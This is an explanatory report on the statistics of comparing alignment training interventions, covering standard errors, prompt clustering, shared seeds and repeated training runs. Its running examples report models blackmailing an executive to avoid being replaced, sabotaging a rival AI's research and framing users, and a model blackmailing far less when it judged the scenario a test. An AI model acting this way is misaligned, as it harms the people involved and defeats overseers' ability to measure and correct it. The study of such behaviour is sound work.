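# Statistical design for comparing alignment interventions under noisy behavioural evaluations

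## What is being compared, and why can the scores differ by chance?

Developers can change how a language model behaves by changing its training, for example by adding a dataset, rewriting example answers or rewarding different behaviour. Researchers call such a change an alignment intervention when it is meant to make the model act as its developers intend, for instance to stop it deceiving the people it works for. To find out whether an intervention worked, a laboratory trains one model with it and another without it, then gives both a behavioural evaluation, which is a set of prompts or simulated situations that measures how often a model behaves in a particular way. The two scores will nearly always differ. Some of the difference may come from the intervention and some from chance, because training, prompting, answering and grading all involve steps that would come out differently if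 repeated. Statistical design means arranging and analysing such comparisons so that a reader can distinguish the effect of the intervention from chance.

### A fall to 15%, and a fall to 3%

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it (a "honeypot"). They then sampled responses and used a language model to keep only the transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 (training it further) on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered its rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%.

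Kutasov and colleagues then generated the responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the text that a model reads before a conversation, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly within society's rules. The assistant refused the temptation in these transcripts too, but it more often reasoned about its values while doing so. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. They conclude that training on examples of admirable reasoning works better than training on examples of good conduct alone.

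Each percentage averages three evaluations, so 15% could mean 15% on all three, or 5%, 10% and 30%. In the blackmail scenario, described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the model plays an email agent at a fictional company. It reads that a new executive will have it replaced that day and that the executive is having an affair. The prompt rules out honest ways to prevent the replacement, for example by implying that nobody can reach the chief executive in time. The other two evaluations, described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, give the model a chance to sabotage a competing AI's research or to frame a user for serious crimes.

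It is hard to judge how reliable the seven-point fall is, because Kutasov and colleagues do not report how many training runs or sampled responses lie behind any of these figures in the text, captions or appendix. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, does not give these numbers either. The longer text mentions error bars only once, when dropping one step from a different data pipeline moved a rate to 2%, "within error bars", and it does not define what the bars span. Kutasov and colleagues did repeat some of the measurements after cutting every dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts, and found similar results, though they do not give the repeated figures. Because a smaller dataset requires a fresh training run, this is some evidence against a fluke.

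### From recipe to percentage

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) defines a recipe as a fixed base model, training data, procedure with its settings, and software, together with a policy on which choices to leave to chance. A training run executes the recipe once and produces a checkpoint, which is one set of model weights. A random seed fixes the choices left to chance, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. A different seed gives a different checkpoint, which sometimes performs very differently. For example, a single recipe for RoBERTa-large, a small older model, scored about 0.97 in most runs but missed the required standard in about one run in five.

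Scores also depend on which prompts the evaluator picks from an endless supply of possible situations. Anthropic measured a blackmail rate of 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the story contained both a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals, and 25% when it contained the threat alone. Kutasov and colleagues found that even changing the AI's name in a sabotage story changed the rate.

Given a prompt, the model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same checkpoint may blackmail the executive on one attempt and accept its replacement on the next. Then a judge, a language model that grades another model's responses, decides whether the transcript counts as misaligned. In *Agentic misalignment* the judge was Claude Sonnet 3.7, with some fixed text-matching rules, and a judge can err. Averaging the verdicts adds no chance of its own, but all the chance from the earlier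 steps is still in the average:

observed score = long-run rate of the recipe + luck of the run + luck of the prompts + luck of the responses + error of the judge

A recipe with a long-run rate of 18% could therefore have a reported rate of 15%. This would happen if a lucky run lowered the rate by 2 points, mild prompts lowered it by 1.5, a slightly unlucky draw of responses raised it by 0.5, and the judging errors cancelled out.

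### Two checkpoints or two recipes?

An evaluation can compare two checkpoints or the two recipes that trained them. Someone choosing which of two finished models to release needs to know which checkpoint misbehaves less, and enough prompts and responses will settle that. A laboratory that develops training methods usually needs to know whether a recipe would produce a better-behaved model if someone ran it again, because it will apply the recipe to its next model and won't release the checkpoints from the experiment. The conclusion about admirable reasoning is a claim about recipes, so the comparison of 15% with 3% has to represent all the runs that the two recipes could have produced. The 22% appears to be the score of the existing Claude Sonnet 4 model, so the first fall compares one existing checkpoint with the product of a recipe.

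For claims about training recipes, the relevant sample size is the number of training runs. "Training seeds are the units of replication," as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts it, and 200 evaluation questions do not amount to 200 independent seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) had already introduced a method for comparing training procedures that treats the seeds and the finite test set as separate sources of chance. The method resamples both many times to measure how much the result varies.

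Stability within one training run does not show that results vary little between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that it can, and that one seed is therefore sometimes enough. Its example is a result that varied by only 1.6 percentage points across sampling temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. But changing the temperature or the prompts does not change the weights, so it reveals nothing about the weights another seed would have produced. A RoBERTa run that scored 0.97 could look steady on every such check while one run in five of the same recipe failed. The paper's rule of thumb is sounder than its argument, because it accepts single seeds only for measuring one system, not for comparing training methods.

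### The basic concepts, with numbers

The real counts are missing, so suppose the 22% and the 15% each come from 400 independent responses. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a rate p measured on n independent responses, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives √(0.15 × 0.85/400) = 0.0179, or 1.79 percentage points, for the 15%, and 2.07 points for the 22%. The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, so for the seven-point difference it is √(1.79² + 2.07²), or about 2.7 points.

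The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the true difference is zero, for example that both variants misbehave 18.5% of the time. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a gap at least as large as the one observed. Seven points is 2.6 standard errors, and chance alone produces a gap that large in either direction about 1% of the time, so p is about 0.01. This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 1.6 to 12.4 points. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference.

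Charts often don't make clear whether their error bars show standard errors or confidence intervals. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI laboratories mostly draw bars of one standard error, which capture the true value only about 68% of the time, and often leave them unlabelled. Whether the 2% mentioned earlier was "within error bars" depends on which kind of bar is meant. The full pipeline in that experiment had a rate of about 1%. With 400 responses, a bar of one standard error around 1% ends at 1.5%, while a 95% interval reaches 2% or slightly beyond.

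A *false positive* is a declared difference where none exists. A laboratory that declares a difference whenever p is below 0.05 will do so for about five of every 100 pairs of identical variants. *Power* is the probability that a planned test detects an effect of a stated size when that effect exists. If the true rates are 22% and 15%, a test with 400 responses per variant has 73% power, so it would miss the difference more than a quarter of the time.

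The number 400 was a guess, and Anthropic's own sample sizes vary widely. Its blackmail rates in *Agentic misalignment* come from 100 samples each, while for the Sonnet 4.5 system card it ran about 52,000 prompts per model from the expanded suite. The same seven-point gap is much stronger evidence of a real difference with 52,000 prompts than with 100 samples. The last column of the table applies the same test to recipes, with one run of each, and also assumes that scores from repeated runs of a recipe have a standard deviation of three points.

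| Responses per variant | Standard error of the difference | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Power | False positives about recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 points | −3.7 to 17.7 | 0.20 | 25% | 12% |
| 400 | 2.7 points | 1.6 to 12.4 | 0.01 | 73% | 29% |
| 52,000 | 0.24 points | 6.5 to 7.5 | below 0.001 | nearly 100% | 91% |

The last column rises because the test accounts only for chance variation in the responses. Two single runs of equally good recipes would typically differ by 3 × √2 = 4.2 points, however many responses the evaluator collects. As the standard error shrinks, the test flags ever smaller real differences between the two checkpoints, even though these differences come from chance in training and not from the recipes.

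By the same arithmetic, the evidence for the fall from 15% to 3% is stronger. Even with only 100 responses per checkpoint, 12 points is three standard errors, so the two checkpoints almost certainly differ. The fall is also 2.8 times the assumed 4.2 points of noise between runs, compared with 1.7 times for the seven-point fall. The rate fell further, to about 1%, when Kutasov and colleagues enlarged the better-reasoned dataset to about 85 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which adds support. The published figures do not show whether the seven-point fall is a real effect of the recipe or an ordinary difference between runs.

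### Errors that more data will not remove

The errors described so far are random. They can raise or lower a score, and they shrink as runs, prompts and responses accumulate. Bias, by contrast, shifts scores in the same direction every time. If a judge misses one harmful transcript in ten, a true rate of 22% is measured as 19.8% on average, whether the evaluator collects 100 responses or 52,000. A bias that affects both variants equally does limited damage to a comparison. If the other variant's true rate is 15%, the same judge measures it as 13.5%, and the gap narrows from 7 points to 6.3. A bias that affects one variant more than the other is worse, because it can create a gap or hide one.

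A likely example is a dataset that teaches a model to recognise the test, which could lower its score without changing its conduct elsewhere. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting in the blackmail scenario, whether it was in an evaluation. Over 500 samples, it blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% when it stated that it was in an evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues mention that Anthropic trained only two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypots resembling the evaluation. Sonnet 4.5 considered the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from the suite, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had voiced suspicion of a test in all three scenario families (groups of prompts built on the same underlying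 situation), and the suite held only many similar variants of three core scenarios. Much else in the training of these models had also changed, so these results do not establish that training on honeypots caused the suspicion. Another 52,000 prompts of the same kind would not help to find the cause, which is a reason to look at separate audits. In those audits, Kutasov and colleagues saw no benefit from their direct training on honeypots.

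Selection is another source of bias. The 3% is the score of the best of eight injected instructions, and the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate how well that instruction works.

### How often do papers report uncertainty?

Missing error bars are common in the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) searched 46,114 papers from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences and reviewed the 445 that introduced or substantially revised a benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Arawjo and others cite this figure as the share that ran statistical tests, but it also includes papers that gave only an uncertainty estimate, so the share that ran a test may be lower. About 8% of the reviewed papers were on alignment, and the review did not cover studies of training interventions.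 *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a difference published without an uncertainty estimate is not necessarily noise.

Published results often omit basic settings too. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them, such as the sampling temperature.

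Evidence on alignment research is limited. In a pilot for a larger study, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers without a second coder. Nine discussed their limitations in substance (95% confidence interval 60% to 98%). None cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team study of its main claim (0% to 28%). In a separate audit of eight alignment papers, Navaie found almost no structured accounting of uncertainty, such as a register of unknowns or a quantified residual risk. The pilot did not count standard errors or repeated training runs, so it does not show how often alignment papers report either.

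## How much do the prompts and sampled responses move a score?

Even when the two checkpoints are fixed, their scores can vary with which prompts are chosen and which responses are sampled. These two sources of variation call for different remedies, so it helps to measure them separately.

### Splitting the variance

Let pᵢ be the probability that a checkpoint misbehaves on prompt i. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as random draws from an endless supply of possible prompts and splits each result into two parts:

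sᵢ = pᵢ + eᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the response is misaligned and 0 if not, and eᵢ is the chance departure of that response from the prompt's own rate. The departures average zero on every prompt, so they are uncorrelated with the rates and the variances add:

Var(s) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is the *prompt variance*, which is large when some prompts provoke the behaviour far more than others. The second is the *response variance*, which comes from differences between repeated responses to the same prompt. For a behaviour with an overall rate p, the two always sum to p(1 − p), so the simple formula √(p(1 − p)/n) works when each of n prompts receives one response.

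If each prompt receives K responses, averaging them divides the response variance by K and leaves the prompt variance alone. Averaging over n prompts then divides both:

variance of the score = (prompt variance + response variance / K) / n

More responses can therefore never push the variance below the prompt variance divided by n. Only more prompts can do that.

Recent alignment papers differ widely in how they divide their samples between prompts and responses per prompt. Two papers use prompts from an evaluation of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave broadly. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) samples 100 responses to each of 8 prompts, and in a second evaluation 25 responses to each of 48 prompts. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) samples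 one response to each of 72 prompts. The table applies these designs to two invented checkpoints that both misbehave 20% of the time. Checkpoint X misbehaves 40% of the time on half of prompts and never on the rest, so its prompt variance is 0.04 and its response variance is 0.12. Checkpoint Y misbehaves 80% of the time on a quarter of prompts and never on the rest, so its prompt variance is 0.12 and its response variance is 0.04.

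| Prompts × responses | Total responses | Standard error, X | Standard error, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 100 | 800 | 7.2 points | 12.3 points |
| 48 × 25 | 1,200 | 3.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 72 × 1 | 72 | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 800 × 1 | 800 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

For both checkpoints, one response to each of 72 prompts measures the overall rate better than 800 responses to eight prompts. An analyst who treated those 800 responses as independent would report a standard error of 1.4 points, which is five to nine times too small. Miller warns against pooling responses this way. The 1.4-point figure would be roughly right only if the eight prompts were the only ones of interest, because variance between prompts would then not add to the error.

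The number of responses worth sampling per prompt depends on how the variance splits between prompts and responses. In Miller's example the prompts' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a prompt variance of 1/12 and a response variance of 1/6. Compared with one response per prompt, two responses cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

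An evaluator needs at least two responses per prompt to separate prompt variance from response variance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because the noise floor cannot be estimated from a single run. The variance between the prompts' average scores overstates the prompt variance, because some response noise remains in each average. To correct for this, the analyst has to subtract the response variance divided by K, the number of responses per prompt. The correction matters most for differences between two similar models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, with five responses per question on a mathematics benchmark, the uncorrected estimate was about 70% off even with 2,000 questions.

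Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to zero to remove response noise. In a true/false test with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero turns every rate into 0 or 1, which triples the prompt variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one response per prompt stays the same, but sampling more responses per prompt no longer reduces any of it. The evaluator also ends up measuring the model at a setting that its users may never use.

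### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the analyst can take the difference dᵢ on each prompt and work with those. The variance of the average difference is

Var(d̄) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

where A and B are the two checkpoints' average scores on a prompt. The covariance is positive when the checkpoints tend to misbehave on the same prompts, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. In practice the analyst can skip the covariance and compute the standard error from the differences directly:

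standard error = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Here is an invented example with five prompts and 100 responses per prompt from each checkpoint.

| Prompt | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| 3 | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 22% | 15% | 7 |

In squared percentage points, the variances between prompts are 582.5 for A and 337.5 for B, and the covariance is 437.5. Ignoring the covariance gives a standard error of √(920/5) = 13.6 points, while the paired formula gives √(45/5) = 3.0 points. With only five prompts, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small, so we use 2.78 from the t-distribution, which allows for estimating the variance from few values. The 95% interval for the seven-point difference then runs from −1.3 to 15.3 points, which includes zero.

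These checkpoints agree almost perfectly about which prompts are tempting, and real ones will agree less. When the two prompt variances are equal and the prompts' rates have a correlation of r, pairing removes a share r of the prompt variance. (Miller works through a case with a correlation of 0.5 and puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

Pairing does not reduce response noise, because the two checkpoints' responses to a prompt are separate random draws. In the example, response noise makes up about half of the remaining variance of 45, even with 100 responses per prompt. With one response per prompt, the paired standard error would be about 21 points.

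### Which part is larger in practice?

Wang measured prompt noise and response noise on more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly using published question-by-question results. At ordinary temperatures (0.7 to 1), the response noise in a paired comparison usually exceeded the prompt noise. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, for instance, the prompt part of the standard error was typically less than half the response part. Wang's explanation is that language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so the same questions are hard for models of similar overall ability, and pairing cancels most of the prompt variance.

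HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how much this can matter. For two models that each solve about half of the problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Either pairing the problems or averaging many answers brings this down to about 8 points. Doing both brings it to between 2 and 4, because each step removes the noise that the other leaves behind. (A true difference of exactly the threshold size would reach significance only about half the time, so a study planned for 80% power needs a larger one.)

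One exception is a code-reasoning benchmark at temperature 0.2, where the prompt noise was the larger part. Wang also notes that, with enough averaging, a model that is right 61% of the time on every question will differ statistically significantly from one that is right 60% of the time, so someone still has to decide whether a one-point difference matters.

All of this evidence comes from tests with correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether it carries over to other evaluations. There are reasons to expect a different split for behaviour. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and sampled 20 responses to each, at four temperatures. The verdict never changed on 72% to 82% of the requests, depending on the model. Those where it did change were mostly borderline, especially requests for copyrighted text.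 A request that both checkpoints always refuse adds neither signal nor noise to the difference between their scores, so a comparison on 876 prompts like Larsen's may depend on only a couple of hundred of them.

An alignment intervention may also work in some situations and fail in others. The score differences would then vary from prompt to prompt, and pairing would remove less of the prompt variance than it does for two general models of similar ability. Larsen did not compare checkpoints before and after an intervention, so the study gives no paired split to compare with Wang's. For single models, *CyclicJudge* (2026) found more variance between prompts than between responses on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, but both variances were much smaller on simulated ten-turn therapy sessions. Because these results differ so much, it is sensible to run a pilot with several responses per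 prompt on the evaluation in question.

### Prompts built from one template

The formulas so far assume the prompts are independent draws. Many behavioural evaluations break this assumption because they draw their prompts from a few scenario families. If an intervention works on one version of a scenario, it will probably work on the others, so a hundred versions of one scenario provide much less information than a hundred separate scenarios.

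Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. A cluster is any group of related prompts, such as a scenario family. For paired differences the formula is

clustered standard error = (1/n) √{ Σ over clusters [ Σ within the cluster (dᵢ − d̄) ]² }

To calculate a clustered standard error, the analyst adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring. If the deviations in a cluster are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they tend to have the same sign, the totals are large and so is the standard error. Suppose prompts 1 to 3 in the example above are versions of one story and prompts 4 and 5 are versions of another. The deviations from the average of 7 are 8, 3 and 3 in the first cluster and −7 and −7 in the second. The totals are therefore 14 and −14, and the clustered standard error is √392/5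 = 4.0 points, compared with 2.7 when every prompt is treated as its own cluster.

On real evaluations of Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering made the standard error three times as large for DROP, where many questions share a passage, but only 1.1 times as large for RACE-H, another reading test.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether an evaluator can predict this loss beforehand. The *design effect*, a measure from survey statistics, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with the same number of unrelated prompts. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per cluster and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Qiu used school mathematics problems built from templates, for which ρ was 0.74. Ten variants of each of ten templates have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so the 100 problems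 give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. In repeated draws, the score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points with ten templates and 2.7 points with a hundred. The observed ratio, about 3.5, is higher than the predicted √7.7 = 2.8 because the hundred templates were a large part of a limited pool, so their score varied less between draws than the formula assumes.

The effect of clustering can be smaller than this. Qiu's typical ρ was only about 0.04 for programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from. These values also describe the scores of single models. A paired comparison depends on the ρ of the score differences, which may be lower because a story that shifts both checkpoints' scores equally cancels out.

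Miller's formula works poorly with few clusters. In the example with two stories, the two totals must be equal and opposite because deviations from an average sum to zero, so they provide only one independent number for estimating the variation between stories. Qiu measured the same problem in the cluster bootstrap, a related method that redraws whole clusters at random many times and records how much the score moves. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time, compared with 51% for intervals that ignored the templates. On the programming tasks, the bootstrap intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one.

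Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ from earlier results on other templates and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. For single-attempt scores on concentrated designs, this raised coverage to 93–98%. An evaluation with three core stories has the same problem, and we cannot estimate from its own data how much a fourth story would differ. Even with better standard errors, we would not know whether results from a few stories generalise to the situations a model will encounter.

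### When prompts share random numbers

Even unrelated prompts can give correlated results if the software uses one random seed for all of them. The variance of an average of n scores is the sum of their variances and the covariances of all ordered pairs, divided by n². The simple formulas assume the covariances are zero, but a shared seed can make them positive.

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found this using 400 test cases and seven open models in Agent Security Bench, which measures how often an AI agent falls for an attack hidden among its tools. The seed was the hash seed of the programming language Python, which happened to decide the order in which the benchmark listed the agent's tools. The models always picked the most likely next token, so the seed did not affect how they chose words. A single seed ordered the tools in all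 400 cases. Each group of 40 cases shared the same two ordinary tools, so a seed that put one of them first probably did so in many cases.

The variance of the attack success rate across seeds averaged 1.7 times the value predicted for independent cases. Simulated independent cases produced a ratio that high only 1.6% of the time. Bounite and Iklassov then gave each case its own shuffle, computed from a secret key and the case's contents, and the ratio fell to 0.9, close to the expected 1. They measured the second ratio on three of the seven models, with twelve keys each.

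If the true variance is 1.7 times the reported one, the true standard error is 1.3 times the reported one, and a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has a real rate of about 13%. Clustered standard errors don't correct this, because a shared seed makes the whole evaluation one cluster and a single run has no other cluster to compare it with. The same could happen with sampled text if the software restarted its random number generator from the same seed for every prompt.

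Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable without making it more accurate. Bounite and Iklassov also sorted the tools alphabetically and then reversed the list. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 48.2% with the sorted list and 29.5% with the reversed list, because the benchmark's naming pattern put the attacker's tool first in one list and last in the other.

Sharing random numbers across the two arms of a comparison, by contrast, helps. When Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence on Llama-3.1-8B with six keys for the defended runs and six others for the undefended runs, the success rate appeared to fall by 3.2 points. With the same six keys in both arms, so that each case had the same tool order with and without the defence, it fell by 4.8 points. The 1.6-point difference came from chance differences between the two sets of keys. A later test, with eight new matched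 keys and a plan fixed in advance, also found a 4.8-point drop (p = 0.016).

A good default is therefore to use a different random seed for each prompt, but the same seed for both checkpoints on that prompt. This works well for randomising the order of tools, the order of answer options or the names in a story. It probably helps less with sampling words, because two checkpoints with different weights soon write different texts, and the shared random numbers are then applied to unrelated word choices.

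### Few prompts and rare behaviour

A successful intervention often leaves a rate near zero, where the ordinary standard error is unreliable. If a checkpoint misbehaves in none of 50 responses, the formula gives √(0 × 1/50) = 0 and a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, which would wrongly rule out any misbehaviour. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. The approximation is poor when there are few results or the rate is near 0% or 100%, because the real distribution is lopsided.

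Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with true rates between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower in smaller evaluations. The ordinary bootstrap also failed, since resampling 50 zeros yields only zeros. Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions but recommend other methods below a few hundred.

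One is the Wilson interval, which asks which true rates could plausibly have produced the observed one. For an observed rate p in n independent responses, with z = 1.96, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± (z/2n) √(4np(1 − p) + z²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0 and n = 50, both terms in the numerator are 0.0384, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.0768/1.0768, or 7.1%. Another option is a Bayesian interval, computed by treating all rates as equally likely at first and then updating on the data.

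| Misaligned responses | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.5% to 10.4% |

Zero failures in 50 trials is thus compatible with a true failure rate of 7%. The same uncertainty affects thresholds. *Trait-space Monitoring* calls a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6% of its scoreable responses are misaligned, which takes five responses if all 72 are scoreable. The Wilson interval for 5 of 72 runs from 3.0% to 15.2%, so a checkpoint that just exceeds the threshold could easily have a true rate below 6%.

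When two checkpoints produce few events, the choice of method can determine whether they are judged to differ. Suppose one misbehaves in 5 of 50 responses and the other in none of 50. The normal approximation gives p = 0.02. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways five events could fall among the 100 responses, gives p = 0.06. Bowyer and colleagues found that this test tends to be too cautious in small samples. Their Bayesian method gives a 98.7% probability that the second checkpoint has the lower rate.

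These calculations treat the 50 responses as independent, so the intervals are too narrow if the responses come from ten versions of each of five stories. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered evaluations, intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors were also too narrow. The only method with correct coverage was a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate and estimates how widely those rates vary.

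## How much does repeating the training move a score?

With more prompts and better standard errors, researchers can measure one checkpoint's score more precisely, but they cannot tell how another run of the same training recipe would have scored.

### What changes from one run to the next

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The random seed set the starting values of some of those matrices and the order of the training examples. Runs with different seeds used the same data, settings and number of steps.

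Reinforcement learning leaves more to chance because the model generates responses and becomes more likely to produce the ones that are rewarded, so a lucky response early on changes what it generates and learns from later. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), training adjusts an image that a small model receives as input. Every run starts from the same image, and the seed changes only the order of the prompts and the sampled responses. On four tasks the standard deviation across three seeds was about 2 to 3 points, but on a fifth, ToolMind, the three runs ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%.

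Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same result either. For *LODESTAR* (2026), a question-answering system trained by reinforcement learning, a repeat with the same seed moved the average score by 0.0010. The difference came from the order in which the hardware added numbers, the sampled responses and the way the work was spread across devices. Changing the seed that built the training file gave a standard deviation of 0.0054, so most of the variation there depended on the seed.

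Repeating only the last stage of training also leaves out variation from the earlier stages. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking one of its rules. After 60 steps of rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests and the original model to 82%. By 120 steps the gap had almost closed. Khursheed and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning and plotted every run to show the spread. But the repeats start from fixed checkpoints of the constitution training, so they capture only the random variation in the last stage. Repeating the constitution training as well might have produced models whose advantage over the original lasted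 for more or fewer steps.

### Why the training run is the unit of replication

An experimenter applies an intervention to a training run, and every response from the resulting checkpoint shares that run's luck. A run is therefore a cluster, like the scenario families discussed earlier. Let σ² be the *run-to-run variance*, the variance of a recipe's true score across repeated runs. With R runs per arm, N responses per run and an average rate of p, the variance of the difference between the arms is approximately

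2σ²/R + 2p(1 − p)/(RN)

Suppose two recipes score 20% and 12%, so their mean p is 16% and the difference is 8 points. Each run answers 300 prompts once, and σ is 4 points. With one run per arm, the first term is 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032 and the second is 2 × 0.16 × 0.84/300 = 0.0009. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 6.4 points.

| Design | Standard error | 8 points, in standard errors |
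|---|---|---|
| 300 responses per arm, runs ignored | 3.0 points | 2.7 |
| One run per arm, 300 responses | 6.4 points | 1.3 |
| One run per arm, unlimited responses | 5.7 points | 1.4 |
| Five runs per arm, 300 responses each | 2.9 points | 2.8 |

An analyst who ignores the runs would call the difference highly significant (p = 0.008). That is correct for the two checkpoints, but for the recipes a gap this large is unremarkable. Unlimited prompts barely help, because they remove only the second term. The 300 responses from one run are as informative about the recipe as 66 responses that each come from a separately trained model, and even an infinite number are worth only 84. (How to divide a fixed budget between runs and responses is a question for the section on sample size.)

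The formula is approximate because it treats all responses as independent, whereas every run usually answers the same prompts. As in any paired comparison, the shared difficulty of the prompts cancels, but variation in how well the intervention works from prompt to prompt does not. Only adding prompts, rather than runs, reduces the error from this variation.

A common mistake is to add response noise to the observed spread of scores across repeated runs, which already includes it. In the example, response noise has a standard deviation of 2.1 points per run, so if the runs' true scores have a standard deviation of 4.0, their observed scores would have a standard deviation of √(4.0² + 2.1²) = 4.5. Multiplying this observed figure by √(2/R) gives the standard error of the difference. The analyst needs to subtract the response noise only when predicting the effect of using a different number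 of responses.

### Drawing conclusions from a handful of runs

With several runs per arm, a simple analysis is to reduce each run to one score and compare the two groups of scores. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is again too small for so few scores, and the t-distribution gives a larger one. If each arm has R runs and the two arms have similar spreads, the t-distribution has 2R − 2 *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. With one run per arm there are none, so the standard error cannot be estimated from the data.

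The table shows how many standard errors the gap must reach for p < 0.05, and how many points that is in the example above. The last column is for a different method, the permutation test.

| Runs per arm | Critical value of t | Gap needed in the example | Smallest possible permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 19.5 points | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 10.3 points | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 7.8 points | 0.029 |
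| 5 | 2.31 | 6.6 points | 0.008 |

Adding a third run per arm nearly halves the gap needed for statistical significance, mostly because it gives a much better estimate of the spread. If the observed spread matches the assumed one, an 8-point difference with five runs per arm has a p-value of 0.02 and a 95% interval from 1.4 to 14.6 points.

A *permutation test* doesn't assume that scores follow a normal distribution. If the intervention did nothing, the labels on the runs are arbitrary, so the analyst reassigns them in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Suppose three control runs score 24%, 19% and 17%, and three treated runs score 15%, 12% and 9%. There are 20 ways to pick which three of the six count as treated. Only the real assignment and the one that swaps the two groups give a gap of 8 points, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. This is the smallest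 p-value possible with three runs in each group, and even a gap of 80 points would not lower it. A t-test on the same scores gives p = 0.04, but only because it assumes normality, and six scores are too few to check that assumption.

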